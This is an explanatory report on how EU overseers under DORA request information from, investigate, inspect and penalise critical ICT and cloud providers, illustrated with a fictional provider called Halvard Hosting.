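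The Commission limited the item on production and test systems to those that the provider or its subcontractors use to serve EU financial entities, directly or indirectly. It did not repeat this limit for monitoring systems, but the overseers can still demand only the data they need for their work under DORA. For instance, they could not ask how many chips an AI developer had rented unless they needed the number for that work, even though a cloud provider's server monitoring might record it.

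The Commission prescribes a template for information about subcontractors. The provider must name each one, describe its work and the sites it works from, and state what access it has to sensitive data. It must also give the dates of the subcontractor's latest continuity tests over the past three years and of the provider's own audits. If a provider has hired another company to run its overnight support, the overseers can learn who has access to the banks' data during those hours, which the banks themselves may not know.

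The provider must send all requested information through secure electronic channels that the Lead Overseer chooses, follow the structure set out in the request, and show where in its documents each answer is. This last requirement should make it harder to hide unfavourable facts in long policy documents.

### General investigations

A general investigation gives the team more time and lets it question people. The Lead Overseer opens it by a decision that must state the subject, the purpose, the possible penalties and the provider's legal remedies. The team carries a written authorisation that repeats the subject and purpose and, under the ESAs' guide, names the investigators. Before they start, the Lead Overseer tells the competent authorities of the provider's financial customers what it plans to investigate and who will do it.

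Under Article 38, investigators may examine relevant records and data in any medium and take certified copies or extracts. A certified copy shows what a record contained on a given date, even if someone later edits the original. Investigators may also summon the provider's representatives to explain facts or documents, and record their answers. For example, Halvard's head of operations might have to explain why the logs show no backup test for 14 months.

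Anyone else can refuse an interview, including a former engineer, a subcontractor's employee, and probably a current engineer who does not represent the company. The people who know most about a failure may therefore be free to stay silent, though the investigators can still ask management the same questions.

Investigators can also request records of telephone and data traffic. DORA does not define these, but such records usually show who contacted whom and when, without the content. They might show whether Halvard's night shift alerted management when a system failed. National authorities can demand data traffic records from telecommunications operators only if national law permits it and they reasonably suspect a breach of DORA. Article 38 sets neither condition for investigators.

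The provider must submit to the investigation and can face periodic penalty payments if it withholds records or gives incomplete answers. Investigators need an inspection to enter the premises under their own authority.

The European Supervisory Authorities describe four types of general investigation, which they can combine:

- A regular investigation gives the overseers a broad picture of a provider's business, its most critical services and its risks. They might open one at Halvard soon after designating it.
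- A thematic investigation examines a common risk across providers, such as how they all test their backups. It usually starts with questionnaires and sector-wide data, and may lead to on-site inspections.
- A targeted investigation looks closely at a specific risk at one provider. Although the provider has to submit to it, the ESAs plan to conduct it through off-site work and cooperative meetings.
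- A follow-up investigation checks in detail whether a provider has carried out earlier recommendations, particularly where the risk is high.

The team sets out its findings in a report, and the Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the investigation to adopt any recommendations.

### Who receives the information

The provider sends its answers to the Lead Overseer, and a joint examination team that includes staff from national supervisors analyses them. The Joint Oversight Network learns the outcome of every request and investigation. Under Article 48, the Lead Overseer and the competent authorities must also exchange all relevant information about critical providers that they need for their duties under DORA. For a cloud provider with financial customers in every member state, this exchange involves at least 27 national authorities and the European Central Bank.

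Financial customers receive much less information. The overseers' recommendations are not public, and the competent authorities tell banks only about the risks identified in them. If the overseers found that Halvard's backups were unreliable, its banks would learn of the risk without seeing the server logs.

Banks have good reason to want the authorities to share information. A supervisor that has not heard about a weakness at Halvard cannot judge whether a bank has prepared for it, and may ask the bank to find out what the overseers already know. AFME, an association of banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, commented on the draft rules. It strongly welcomed the exchange between the Lead Overseer and competent authorities, but thought the authorities might diverge over time.

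### Professional secrecy and its exceptions

Article 55 imposes professional secrecy on all confidential information that authorities receive or exchange under DORA. The duty binds everyone who works or has worked for a competent authority, as well as the auditors and experts the authority hires. The regulations that founded the ESAs impose a similar duty on the ESAs' own staff, whom Article 55 does not name. An official who learned about Halvard's weaknesses in 2026 and joined a consultancy in 2028 could not share them with the new employer.

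These people may not pass protected information to any other person or authority unless EU or national law provides for it. The protection therefore depends partly on laws outside DORA. For example, a national law requiring officials to report suspected crimes to a prosecutor could allow disclosure. DORA also lets competent authorities disclose business information they have exchanged if legal proceedings require it, or if the authority that supplied the information agreed to disclosure at the time. Authorities outside the EU receive information under separate cooperation arrangements.

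DORA limits the use of the information mainly by tying the overseers' powers to a specific purpose. The Lead Overseer can demand only what it needs to oversee the provider, and Article 48 covers only exchanges that serve the authorities' duties under DORA. For example, if a team examining a data centre's power supply found signs that an AI developer had understated its training compute, it could not pass them to an AI regulator merely because the regulator would find them useful. Another provision of EU or national law would have to allow it.

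A provider cannot refuse to hand over a document because it contains a trade secret. Article 37 expressly covers business documents and contracts, so confidentiality rules protect them only after the provider has handed them over. In penalty proceedings, a provider may see the overseers' file, but not confidential information or the business secrets of others. If Halvard contested a penalty after a thematic investigation, it could not use the case to read a competitor's security reports.

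DORA's oversight articles contain no clause on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. This could matter after an outage, because companies often ask lawyers to lead the internal review. In competition investigations, EU courts have protected a company's correspondence with independent lawyers but not with its in-house lawyers. A provider could argue that the same rule applies under DORA. If it does, a review led by an outside law firm would have more protection than one led by in-house lawyers.

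The ESAs and competent authorities may process personal data only where they need it for their duties, and must follow EU data protection law. They may keep it until they have finished the work concerned, and for no more than 15 years unless a court case is pending. DORA sets no such limit for technical information, so it requires an authority to delete the name of the engineer who signed a network diagram but not the diagram itself.

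### Customers outside finance

In a shared cloud, information about the provider can also reveal things about its customers. A log from a system that serves both banks and retailers may show which retailers use it, how heavily and at what times. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry association, was concerned that the DORA proposal lacked technical detail on how oversight would work in clouds with many tenants. It also asked for "safe harbour protections" so that providers would not unintentionally compromise the privacy and security of their financial customers' data while complying with the overseers.

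The legislators did not adopt a safe harbour by that name, but they did let providers explain how the annual plan and any recommendations would affect customers outside finance. Providers have no comparable opportunity when overseers make an unplanned request for information, and DORA does not give those customers a right to know that an overseer has received data about them. The customers depend on the provider to remove their details, or on the overseers not to ask for them.

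The technology also offers some protection. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2024), described its lack of visibility into the data customers upload as fundamental to how it runs its cloud. A provider that cannot read a customer's files cannot give them to an overseer. The overseer could still obtain the provider's records of machines, network traffic and usage, which can themselves be commercially sensitive.

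### Whether pooled technical detail becomes a security risk

Providers also worry that attackers could steal the information they hand over. Article 2 covers data-centre locations, access controls, encryption practices, incident response plans and vulnerability scans, which together would help someone plan an attack. If the ESAs collected this information from all 19 critical providers, a single break-in could expose all of it. An attacker would otherwise have to steal it from 19 companies, most of which probably spend far more on security than a public authority can.

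AWS raised this in early March 2024, in its response to the ESAs' consultation on the draft rules. The draft already required providers to send information through secure electronic channels. AWS welcomed that and asked for several additions:

- the same level of security when authorities store and handle the information;
- secure channels when the Lead Overseer shares it with national authorities;
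- a classification system for highly sensitive security data, such as vulnerability scans and the results of threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers;
- safeguards for highly sensitive information that would protect providers, financial entities and customers outside DORA's scope.

On the separate rules for penetration tests, AWS also wanted authorities to share information about vulnerabilities only with those who needed to know it.

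The final rules, which the European Commission adopted in October 2024, contain little of this. Article 4 requires a secure channel from the provider to the Lead Overseer but doesn't cover storage, classification or the channels that authorities use among themselves. One reason may be that DORA asked for rules on the content, structure and format of what providers submit, which arguably left no room for rules on how authorities protect it. The ESAs may well have strict internal procedures, but providers would have to rely on them without a specific guarantee in the delegated regulation.

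AWS's concern is sound, even though AWS was commenting on rules that would apply to itself and critical providers have an interest in handing over less. Professional secrecy deters officials from leaking a vulnerability scan, but it does not stop a hacker from breaking into an official's computer. The examination teams add to the risk because their national members keep their usual place of work. A team with members in Frankfurt, Madrid, Paris and Dublin may need access to the same file from four offices, and a breach at any of them could expose it.

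The overseers can reduce the risk of a leak without a change in the law. Article 38 allows them to copy records but does not oblige them to, so they could read the most sensitive ones on the provider's own systems and take away only their conclusions. They could also ask for a scan of one system instead of all of them, or wait to see the results until the provider has fixed the flaws. But a team that keeps no copy will find it harder to prove a deficiency if the provider disputes it, and a team that waits for repairs may learn of a dangerous flaw too late to warn the banks.

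## How an on-site inspection works

In an on-site inspection, the examination team visits a critical provider, watches how its staff and systems work, and compares this with what the provider has reported. Without such visits, the provider could send the overseers policies, logs and certificates for years without anyone from the team seeing its machines. The legal basis is one short article of DORA, *Article 39 Inspections* (European Union, 2022). Much of the procedure comes from the ESAs' guide of July 2025, which they can revise without a change in the law.

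In that guide, the European Supervisory Authorities describe inspections as a way to collect information that a team cannot observe remotely and to check whether a provider's reports are reliable. They also note that inspections take a lot of resources, so the overseers have to choose them carefully.

Halvard Hosting, the fictional supplier with no backup test in its logs for 14 months, would be a reasonable choice. In this example, it has a head office and two data centres, all in the EU.

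### From the risk assessment to the plan

Every year the overseers put each provider through the Oversight Risk Assessment Process. They identify the risks inherent in the provider's services and external risks, such as attackers, then judge at a high level how far the provider's controls reduce those risks. Halvard holds the account records of 480 banks, so losing data would do great damage however well the company is run. Backups should limit the damage, but nobody knows whether they work until they are tested.

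The assessment determines how often the overseers inspect a provider. Article 39 sets no minimum, so a low-risk provider could in principle go years without a visit. The overseers list the main inspections for the coming year in the provider's annual plan. Halvard sees this plan in draft, so it would probably learn months ahead that the overseers intended to look at its backups. The overseers can also add inspections during the year if they receive worrying information or a new risk emerges in the market.

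The team first collects what it already knows from monitoring and earlier investigations. It then selects the subject areas and the type of visit, and decides what it still needs to learn from the visit. In Halvard's case, the team has the backup policy and the logs but does not know whether a restored copy of a bank's accounts would match the original. The surest way to find out is to watch someone restore one.

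### The decision and the written authorisation

As with a general investigation, the Lead Overseer issues a decision that states the subject and purpose. For an inspection, the decision must also set the start date. Once Halvard receives the decision, it must legally submit to the inspection.

The inspectors must produce their written authorisation before they use their powers, so Halvard's staff can check the names on it at the door.

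The wording of the subject limits what the inspectors can reasonably ask for. If the decision concerns backup and recovery, they can follow the evidence into related systems, such as the controls on who may delete a backup, but they would have a weak basis for asking Halvard what it pays for electricity. A broad description gives the team more freedom, but the provider then has less idea what to prepare and more reason to complain that the overseers are searching for problems without a specific concern.

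The Lead Overseer must inform the competent authorities of the provider's financial customers "in good time" before the inspection starts. These authorities may have useful information. For example, a supervisor in Madrid might know that a bank it supervises waited two days for Halvard to restore a file.

### Announced and unannounced visits

The provider is normally entitled to reasonable notice of a planned on-site inspection. The legislators did not specify a number of days, but they did allow the Lead Overseer to omit notice in two situations:

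- An emergency or crisis makes notice impossible.
- Notice would make the inspection ineffective.

A spreading outage that had stopped payments at 200 banks might justify the first exception to advance notice. The second could apply if the overseers suspected that staff would alter the evidence. For example, if a former engineer told a supervisor that Halvard had been fabricating records of backup tests, three weeks' notice would give the company time to fabricate any records it still lacked.

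The Lead Overseer decides whether an exception applies, and the provider could in practice challenge that judgement only after the inspectors had arrived. A surprise inspection would still be hard to arrange. Article 39 contains no matching exception to the duty to inform competent authorities in good time, and the Lead Overseer must also consult the Joint Oversight Network and the Oversight Forum. Dozens of officials in many countries might therefore know about the visit beforehand. Professional secrecy binds them, but each additional person makes a leak more likely. The overseers could reduce that risk by informing the authorities only the evening before, if that counts as "in good time".

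Surprise would achieve little in most inspections, because they review how well a provider manages a risk, and inspectors can usually learn more about that from its engineers than from its files. The team needs Halvard's backup engineers to be present, accounts on the monitoring systems, safety instructions for the data hall and an escort past equipment that other customers use. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may spend the first morning waiting for access. Preparation also lowers the risk that a test disrupts a live banking system.

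Advance notice gives the provider time to fix problems before inspectors arrive. In three weeks, Halvard could write a missing procedure, repair a broken lock and run its first backup test in over a year, but it could not produce genuine records of the tests it had skipped. After an announced visit, inspectors should therefore trust a long series of old records more than the condition of the building that day.

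### Premises, systems and data

Under Article 39, inspectors may enter any business premises, land or property of the provider, such as head offices, operation centres and secondary premises. For a cloud company, this should include its data centres, the rooms where staff monitor the network, and the offices where engineers write and approve software changes. The Lead Overseer may also conduct inspections off site, although the ESAs regard visiting the premises as the core of an inspection.

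Cloud providers often rent space in buildings that another firm owns and supplies with power. The rented space should count as the provider's business premises, but the generators may belong to the landlord. Article 39 requires critical providers to submit to inspections. Unless the landlord is also a critical provider, the inspection team would probably have to get the landlord's consent to see the generators or rely on any access rights in the provider's lease.

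During an on-site inspection, a team might well spend more time in a meeting room, with a provider's engineer and a large screen, than in a data hall. The European Supervisory Authorities expect the company that represents a provider in the EU to have enough office space for an inspection.

Inspections cover all relevant ICT systems, networks, devices, information and data "either used for, or contributing to" ICT services for financial entities. The database that holds a bank's accounts is used for such a service, while the badge readers, the power monitoring, the tool that distributes software updates and the administrators' laptops contribute to it. If a bank shares a server with a retailer, inspectors can also examine how the provider separates the two customers.

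Some data centres also host government systems. According to DORA's preamble, the law should not affect member states' responsibility for national security, including where supplying information would harm it. A provider that serves a defence ministry might therefore tell the inspectors that it cannot show them a particular hall. The overseers would then have to find out whether any bank depended on equipment in that hall, perhaps with help from the national authority on the team.

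### Entry, seals and locked doors

Article 39 gives officials on site two specific powers. They may enter the premises, and they may seal premises, books or records, but only for as long and as far as the inspection requires. The power to seal files does not include a right to take them away. A seal is typically a numbered sticker or strip across a door or cabinet that shows damage if anyone opens it. Inspectors who need another day with a room full of files can seal it overnight and check in the morning whether anyone has been inside.

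Inspectors' power to seal premises and records works better for paper records than for cloud services. Inspectors could seal a cabinet of backup tapes, but sealing a data hall that was running payments for 480 banks would cause the outage they want to prevent. A physical seal on a server also doesn't stop an administrator from changing its contents over the network.

Article 39 does not specify how to seal a digital record. Inspectors could ask the provider to make the logs read-only, or they could record a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, so inspectors can compute it again later to check whether anyone has edited the file.

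In a general investigation, the law expressly lets the overseers take certified copies and summon the provider's representatives for questioning, but Article 39, which covers on-site inspections, does not mention either power. The European Supervisory Authorities think inspectors can request documents and gather information on site. This seems sensible, since an inspection that covers "information and data" would be of little use if they could not. To avoid a dispute with Halvard's lawyers, the Lead Overseer could open a general investigation on the same subject and rely on the powers of both.

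Article 39 does not mention force, the police or a court warrant, so if Halvard kept its doors locked, the article would not empower inspectors to break in or have the police do so. The Lead Overseer would have to warn Halvard of the consequences, which include daily penalties and the possibility that competent authorities make banks end their contracts with it. In an EU competition inspection, by contrast, if a company refuses to admit European Commission officials, the member state must help them, with the police if necessary and with a court's authorisation where national law requires it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing an inspection or breaking a seal, while Article 39 sets no separate fine for either.

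The omission looks deliberate, because legislators already had a model in EU financial law. The law under which ESMA supervises credit rating agencies provides for police help when someone opposes an inspection.

Force would also achieve less at a cloud provider than in a cartel case. Police officers can force a door and seize documents, but they cannot log in to a control system without the right credentials or work out which of its thousands of settings matter. A provider that let inspectors into the building but gave them no access to its systems would obstruct them about as effectively as one that locked them out. Even an authority with much stronger powers of entry would therefore depend on the provider's engineers.

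### Gathering evidence

On site, the team divides the subject areas among its members. At Halvard, one inspector might examine who can delete backups, another might watch a recovery, and a third might ask managers why nobody noticed that the monthly tests had stopped. The European Supervisory Authorities prefer to work in English, but they follow the EU's 1958 language rules, which presumably allow a German provider to insist on German. It probably helps if at least one inspector can talk to the provider's staff without an interpreter.

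The best test of Halvard's backups would be to restore a bank's accounts from a past date and compare them with the bank's own totals. An inspector could choose the bank and date, ask an engineer to restore the accounts onto a separate machine, and time the recovery. A joint team that includes bank supervisors is well placed to run this check, because the bank's own supervisor could get that day's closing totals directly from the bank. If the totals differ, or if a recovery that Halvard promised within four hours takes eleven, the team has a finding that does not rely on Halvard's paperwork.

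Inspectors cannot repeat the test for every backup, so they need a sample. Suppose Halvard makes 40,000 backups a year and 2% of them are unusable. If inspectors pick *n* backups at random, the chance that all of them work is about 0.98ⁿ. A sample of 60 would miss the problem about 30% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 5%. The inspectors have to draw the sample themselves, because the calculation does not hold if Halvard chooses the backups.

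A team that visits two of a provider's 30 data centres learns about standards only at those two sites. If the provider chose the sites, it probably did not choose the worst.

### What a data centre can show

Visiting a data hall is most useful for checking physical risks. Inspectors can see whether two supposedly independent power cables enter the building through the same duct, whether a door that should be shut is wedged open, and whether the generators have fuel. Plans and certificates can easily miss such things. But there are many questions about a cloud that inspectors can answer only partly, or not at all, by visiting the building.

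| Question | What inspectors can see in the building | Other evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Would a power cut stop the service? | Cables, batteries, generators and fuel | Maintenance records and results of past tests |
| Who can reach the machines? | Guards, doors, cameras and locked cages | Badge logs and a list of people with remote access |
| Which servers run a bank's payments? | Very little, because the racks look alike | Records in the provider's control software |
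| Who can read the bank's data? | How staff store and destroy old disks | Encryption settings and records of who used the keys |
| Could a faulty update reach every site? | Almost nothing | Change records and the software that distributes updates |

An inspector can learn little about particular customers from the building itself because many customers can share the same hardware. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The provider's control software assigns these virtual machines to physical servers and can move them when equipment fails or needs maintenance. The customers using a rack may therefore change from one week to the next, and the inspector needs the control software's records to identify them.

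Encryption limits what inspectors can learn from the disks. A removed disk would probably contain unreadable fragments of many customers' files. The provider may hold the keys in a separate system, or the customer may hold them. This matters little to financial overseers, who want to know whether a bank's data is safe and recoverable and rarely need to read it. The key system deserves more of their attention than the disks, because anyone who can misuse the keys may be able to read the data without entering the building.

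Staff may also run the control software from another city or continent. Large cloud outages often begin with a faulty update or wrong setting in this software, then spread to data centres whose physical equipment is working properly. Inspectors may therefore learn more by visiting an operations centre or head office than by visiting the servers. Article 39 allows inspections of such premises, but if they are outside the EU, the provider must consent and the foreign authority must not object.

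Supervisors and banks had some experience of examining cloud providers before DORA. Examiners from the US Federal Reserve visited an Amazon site in Virginia in 2019. European banks and insurers have also pooled their audits of large cloud providers through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, so that one team can act for many customers. The group audited Google Cloud remotely in 2020, during the pandemic. If auditors could do a useful audit without travelling, much of the evidence must have been available through records, interviews and screens, though a remote auditor would struggle to notice physical problems such as two power cables sharing one duct.

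Relying on control software creates a different problem, because the provider writes and runs it. Watching an engineer search the records is better than receiving a spreadsheet, since the engineer has less opportunity to edit the result, but the records themselves could still be wrong. Inspectors can compare them with evidence the provider does not control, such as a bank's own record of when its service failed or the electricity company's meter readings. If Halvard claims it ran a data centre on generators for six hours on 3 May, the meter readings should show a drop in consumption that day. Any check of the computation behind an AI model would need similar comparisons.

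### The report and the closing meeting

After the visit, the team writes a report of the facts and its preliminary findings, and may request more data to complete it. The team then sends the report to the provider to check. Halvard might point out, for example, that a subcontractor ran a successful recovery test in March and kept the results on its own system. This step should prevent embarrassing mistakes, especially as the overseers link every recommendation to a specific finding. It also gives the provider an early chance to argue for milder wording.

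The overseers check the quality of the report and discuss the material findings with the provider, notably at a closing meeting. The text of the European Supervisory Authorities' guide includes preliminary recommendations and possible deadlines in this discussion, but its diagram shows the team drafting the recommendations afterwards. The order could matter to Halvard. If its engineers know that replacing the backup system will take nine months, they would want to say so before anyone proposes a three-month deadline.

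Recommendations are due within three months of the completion of an inspection, as they are after an investigation. The provider gets 30 calendar days of that time to comment on the draft. This leaves about two months for the report, the quality check, the meeting, the drafting and the consultation of the Oversight Forum, which is short for a hyperscale cloud. The guide does not define when an inspection is complete, so the overseers might gain some time by counting from the closing meeting instead of the last day on site.

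Article 39 does not mention the report, its verification or the closing meeting. To insist on them, a provider would have to rely on other rules, such as its general right under EU law to be heard before an authority takes a measure that would adversely affect it.

### The record since November 2025

The first designations came in November 2025, which left little time for examinations that year. According to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), the ESAs began formal engagement with the providers, drafted oversight plans for 2026 and had the joint examination teams in place by the end of 2025. PwC Legal's summary of the report, *Joint Committee of the ESAs’ Annual Report 2025* (2026), adds that the ESAs appointed the EBA as Lead Overseer for all 19 providers. If that is right, the EBA is responsible for every inspection decision so far, but the claim needs confirmation from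 the ESAs.

The *2026 Work Programme* (2025) of the ESAs' Joint Committee scheduled the first complete oversight cycle for 2026, with "initial examination activities" that might lead to recommendations. It did not specify how many investigations or inspections the ESAs intended to carry out, or on what subjects.

The Paris conference of 2 December 2026 was an obvious occasion to present results. The EBA's event page was titled *The first two years of DORA Oversight*, which suggested a review, although the first providers had been designated only about a year earlier. Business Quarter's account of the conference described the overseers' powers to investigate and inspect, but did not give the number of examinations, their subjects or their findings. Officials may have told the audience more than the magazine printed.

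Clancy (2026) reported the next day, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, that authorities faced calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Patching, which means installing updates that fix known security flaws, would suit inspections because a team can compare the date of an update with the date a provider installed it. But these calls are not evidence that the overseers have examined the problem.

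These sources therefore do not show how many general investigations or inspections the overseers carried out in the first year. They also do not show which of the 19 providers, if any, the overseers visited, what they looked at or what they found.

The ESAs could publish inspection totals with much less risk than details of a provider's weaknesses, which would help attackers. For example, they could report that they had carried out six inspections, four of them on backups, without naming the providers. Banks and legislators could then at least see whether the overseers were using on-site inspections, their most intrusive power.

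In February 2026, ESMA announced that it would significantly extend its direct supervisory work, including on critical technology providers, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA announces increased action in 2027-2029*. Regulatory Council's *Who Should Own DORA Third-Party Risk* reports that the ESAs' joint programme for 2027 also provides for continued oversight of these providers. The most likely source of results is an annual report on the Oversight Forum's activities, which the Joint Committee of the ESAs listed among its planned outputs for 2026. The committee published its general report on 2025 on 24 April 2026, so if it keeps to the same timetable, its account of the first full year of examinations should appear in spring 2027.

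## Recommendations, penalties and appeals

Suppose an inspection confirms that Halvard Hosting, the fictional supplier of banking software, cannot reliably restore its backups. The overseers can recommend that Halvard fix the problem, but they can penalise it only for withholding information about the problem or resisting the inspection, not for leaving the problem unfixed.

This follows from *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (EU, 2022). Its clause on daily penalties covers information, examinations and follow-up reports on what a provider has done about earlier recommendations, but not the recommendations themselves. Halvard therefore risks a penalty for each day it refuses to report whether it has repaired its backups, but not for truthfully reporting that it has done nothing.

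DORA's wording can be confusing because Article 42 uses "non-compliance" for a provider that rejects a recommendation without good enough reasons. This kind of non-compliance leads to public disclosure rather than a daily penalty.

One argument for leaving the final decision with the provider is that Halvard's engineers know its systems better than a visiting team does. Another is that if the overseers ordered a change that then stopped payments at 480 banks, it would be hard to say who was responsible. The drawback is that a provider can keep disagreeing with the overseers for as long as it can bear the consequences.

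### From a finding to a recommendation

Article 35 lists subjects for recommendations, including security measures such as patches and encryption, contract terms that could create a single point of failure, and subcontracting. The overseers may recommend that a provider not sign a particular subcontract if the subcontractor is based outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function, and they see a clear and serious risk. The provider may still sign, although DORA's preamble describes the overseers' power as one "to oppose certain contractual arrangements".

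The European Supervisory Authorities plan to state in their recommendations the outcome they want, the priority of the work and a timeline. They might ask Halvard to be able to restore any bank's accounts within four hours, but let it choose the equipment. Providers might have three to six months for simple repairs and up to one or two years for complex ones.

If the inspection ended on 1 March 2027, the overseers would have until 1 June to adopt the recommendation. Halvard would have 30 calendar days to comment on the draft. These comments are meant to show how the recommendation would affect customers that DORA does not regulate, and to propose ways to limit the harm. If Halvard thinks the recommendation is wrong, it would do better to argue this at the closing meeting and in its formal reply.

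*Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (EU, 2022) requires a critical ICT provider to say that it intends to follow a recommendation, or explain why not, within 60 calendar days of receiving it. A provider that received a recommendation on 1 June would have until 31 July to reply.

If Halvard accepts, the overseers ask for a remediation plan and then progress reports, and close the matter once they are satisfied. If it refuses for a good reason, such as retiring the whole backup system in October, they can amend the recommendation or drop it. The competent authorities receive the plan or the explanation within 10 working days under the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the oversight cooperation and information exchange* (2024).

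The Lead Overseer must publicly name a provider that does not reply or whose explanation is insufficient. Read literally, this leaves out a provider that accepts a recommendation and then does very little. Halvard could promise the repair in July, submit a credible plan and then report a new delay every few months. The overseers could open a follow-up investigation, and the competent authorities could press the banks, but a provider that mainly wants to avoid publicity is less likely to be named if it agrees and delays than if it openly refuses.

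### Naming the provider

The public notice identifies the provider and the type and nature of its non-compliance. It need not describe the weakness in detail, which is sensible because attackers could use those details.

For Halvard, which sells almost entirely to banks, such a notice could do more harm than a penalty. Each customer's board would have to explain to its supervisor why it was staying with Halvard, and competitors would mention the notice in sales meetings. A hyperscale cloud provider has many customers outside finance who may not care about the notice, and its bank customers cannot leave quickly.

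The Lead Overseer can also withhold the notice if it would cause disproportionate damage to the parties or seriously threaten financial markets or stability. This exception is easiest to invoke for the largest providers. Announcing that a cloud running payments for half of Europe's banks has unreliable backups might frighten depositors, whereas the same news about a small supplier would worry its customers. A large provider's lawyers would cite that risk to oppose publication.

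### Making banks suspend the service

If a provider such as Halvard still does not address the risks, a competent authority can, as a last resort, order a bank it supervises to suspend its use of the provider's service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with them. Where necessary, it can make the bank end the contract. The overseers cannot order the provider itself to stop serving banks.

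The authority must first tell the bank about the risks identified in the recommendation, which the bank must take into account in its own risk management. If the authority thinks the bank has not done enough, it informs the Lead Overseer, which normally has 10 working days to give a non-binding assessment of how a suspension would affect the provider. The authority then warns the bank that an order may follow within 60 calendar days if suitable contractual arrangements are still missing. If the bank received the warning on 1 October 2027, an order might come by the end of November, about nine months after the inspection ended. Even then, the authority must give the bank time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

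Before deciding, the authority must weigh how serious the remaining risk is, how long the non-compliance has lasted and whether it was deliberate. It must also consider whether leaving the provider would endanger the bank's operations.

That last consideration makes the threat of a complete suspension hard to believe. Of Halvard's 480 banks, 440 would find migrating highly difficult. Ordering them all to leave within a year could well cause more failed payments than the faulty backups, and both Halvard's managers and the supervisors know this. Alexander (2026) reported in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that risk officers and regulators saw technology concentration as a barrier to resilience. If clearing houses, which are central to financial markets, still need urging to use more cloud providers, many smaller firms probably have no second provider ready either.

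A partial suspension is more credible than a full one. Article 42 covers the "use or deployment" of a service, so a supervisor could presumably stop banks from moving new systems to Halvard while existing ones kept running. This would slow Halvard's growth without causing any payments to fail. A supervisor could also suspend the use of a minor service with many substitutes.

A bank may not need to leave Halvard. It could store a daily copy of its accounts with another company, which would protect it even if Halvard never repaired anything. If several hundred banks had to pay for such copies, many would demand a discount from Halvard or start looking for another provider when their contracts ended. This pressure is slower than a suspension, but the supervisors can apply it without risking an outage.

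Coordination is also difficult because each authority decides for its own banks. The first to order a suspension imposes costs on its banks that banks elsewhere avoid, so every authority has some reason to wait for the others. Under the joint guidelines, the Lead Overseer should tell authorities when their approaches diverge. It can also send them non-binding, non-public opinions if a provider's refusal to follow recommendations could harm a large part of the sector and individual warnings have not produced a consistent response.

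A provider that blocks an inspection also risks losing customers, but Article 42 ties the suspension of its services to risks identified in recommendations. If Halvard refused inspectors entry, the overseers might first have to issue a recommendation that treats the missing evidence as a risk in itself before its services could be suspended.

### How large the daily penalty can be

For refusing information, examinations or follow-up reports, the ceiling is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. If *T* is the yearly turnover, the most the Lead Overseer can charge per day is

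0.01 × *T* / 365.

Penalty payments stop when the provider complies, or after six months at the latest. Over six months (182 days), they total at most 0.5% of one year's turnover.

| Company | Yearly turnover | Highest daily penalty | Total over 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvard Hosting (invented) | €365 million | €10,000 | €1.8 million |
| A provider with round numbers | €100 billion | €2.7 million | €499 million |
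| Microsoft Ireland Operations | $93.1 billion | $2.6 million | $464 million |
| The whole Microsoft group (estimate) | $306 billion | $8.4 million | $1.5 billion |

DORA's penalty accrues daily, at up to 1% of average daily turnover rather than yearly turnover. For the company in the second row, 1% of yearly turnover would be €1 billion, and the penalty takes six months to reach half that amount.

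The two Microsoft rows differ because Article 35 refers to the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider" without specifying whether this means the designated company or its whole group. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names the main American company for some providers, such as IBM and Bloomberg. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it names the subsidiaries Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA and Microsoft Ireland Operations. The Irish company had revenue of $93.1 billion in its latest accounts, according to The Irish Times (2026), while Microsoft (2025) reported group revenue of $76.4 billion for the three months to June 2025, which the table multiplies by four.

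The choice therefore changes Microsoft's maximum penalty by a factor of more than three. The overseers could argue for the group figure, because the ESAs assess whole groups when they decide which providers are critical. The provider could answer that the list names one company and that a penalty needs a clear legal basis. In their guide, the ESAs expect an EU subsidiary to find the money for a penalty "by liaising with the relevant group entities", but that does not determine the size of the penalty.

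Under Article 35, the Lead Overseer "shall" impose a penalty if a provider has not complied after the 30-day grace period. This looks like a duty, but the amount can be far below the ceiling, depending on how serious the failure is, how long it lasts, whether it was intentional and how well the provider cooperates. The Lead Overseer must hear the provider first and may rely only on findings the provider has had a chance to comment on, so the first payment will often come well after the 30 days.

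A later start date also shortens the payment period. The six-month limit runs from the day the Lead Overseer notifies the provider of the penalty decision, but payments start on a date set in that decision. If the Lead Overseer gives Halvard an extra month to produce its logs before payments begin, they can run for only five months.

Penalties are enforceable through national civil procedure. The money goes into the EU's general budget, so the overseers gain nothing from a large penalty. They must publish every penalty they impose, unless publishing it would seriously endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage to the parties.

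### Whether it would deter

The penalty is probably enough to make providers comply in most disputes. Handing over a set of logs takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but it would make little sense to pay €2.7 million a day and appear in a public notice to avoid that. The penalty looks larger still when compared with the business at stake. If a provider with €100 billion of turnover earned €2 billion a year from European finance, the maximum penalty would equal a quarter of that €2 billion.

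Refusing could make financial sense, however, if releasing the records would lose the provider more than €500 million. Suppose a large provider's logs showed that it had misled customers about their backups for years, exposing it to claims worth several billion euros. It could withhold them, pay the penalty for six months and still lose less than by complying. DORA does not say whether the overseers could then repeat the demand and start a new penalty. They would have good reason to try, though the provider could argue with good reason that this defeats the six-month limit.

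The highest penalty based on Microsoft Ireland Operations' own turnover would, for as long as it applied, take around 18% of the company's pre-tax profit, which was $5.2 billion, or about $14 million a day. The same penalty would take less than 1% of the Microsoft group's operating income, which was $34.3 billion in a single quarter, or about $377 million a day. Executives in Dublin would notice the penalty, but those in Redmond might not unless it became public.

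Other EU regimes set higher rates. ESMA's daily penalty for an uncooperative credit rating agency is 3% of average daily turnover, also for up to six months. DORA's legislators had this precedent but chose a rate one third as high for companies with far more money.

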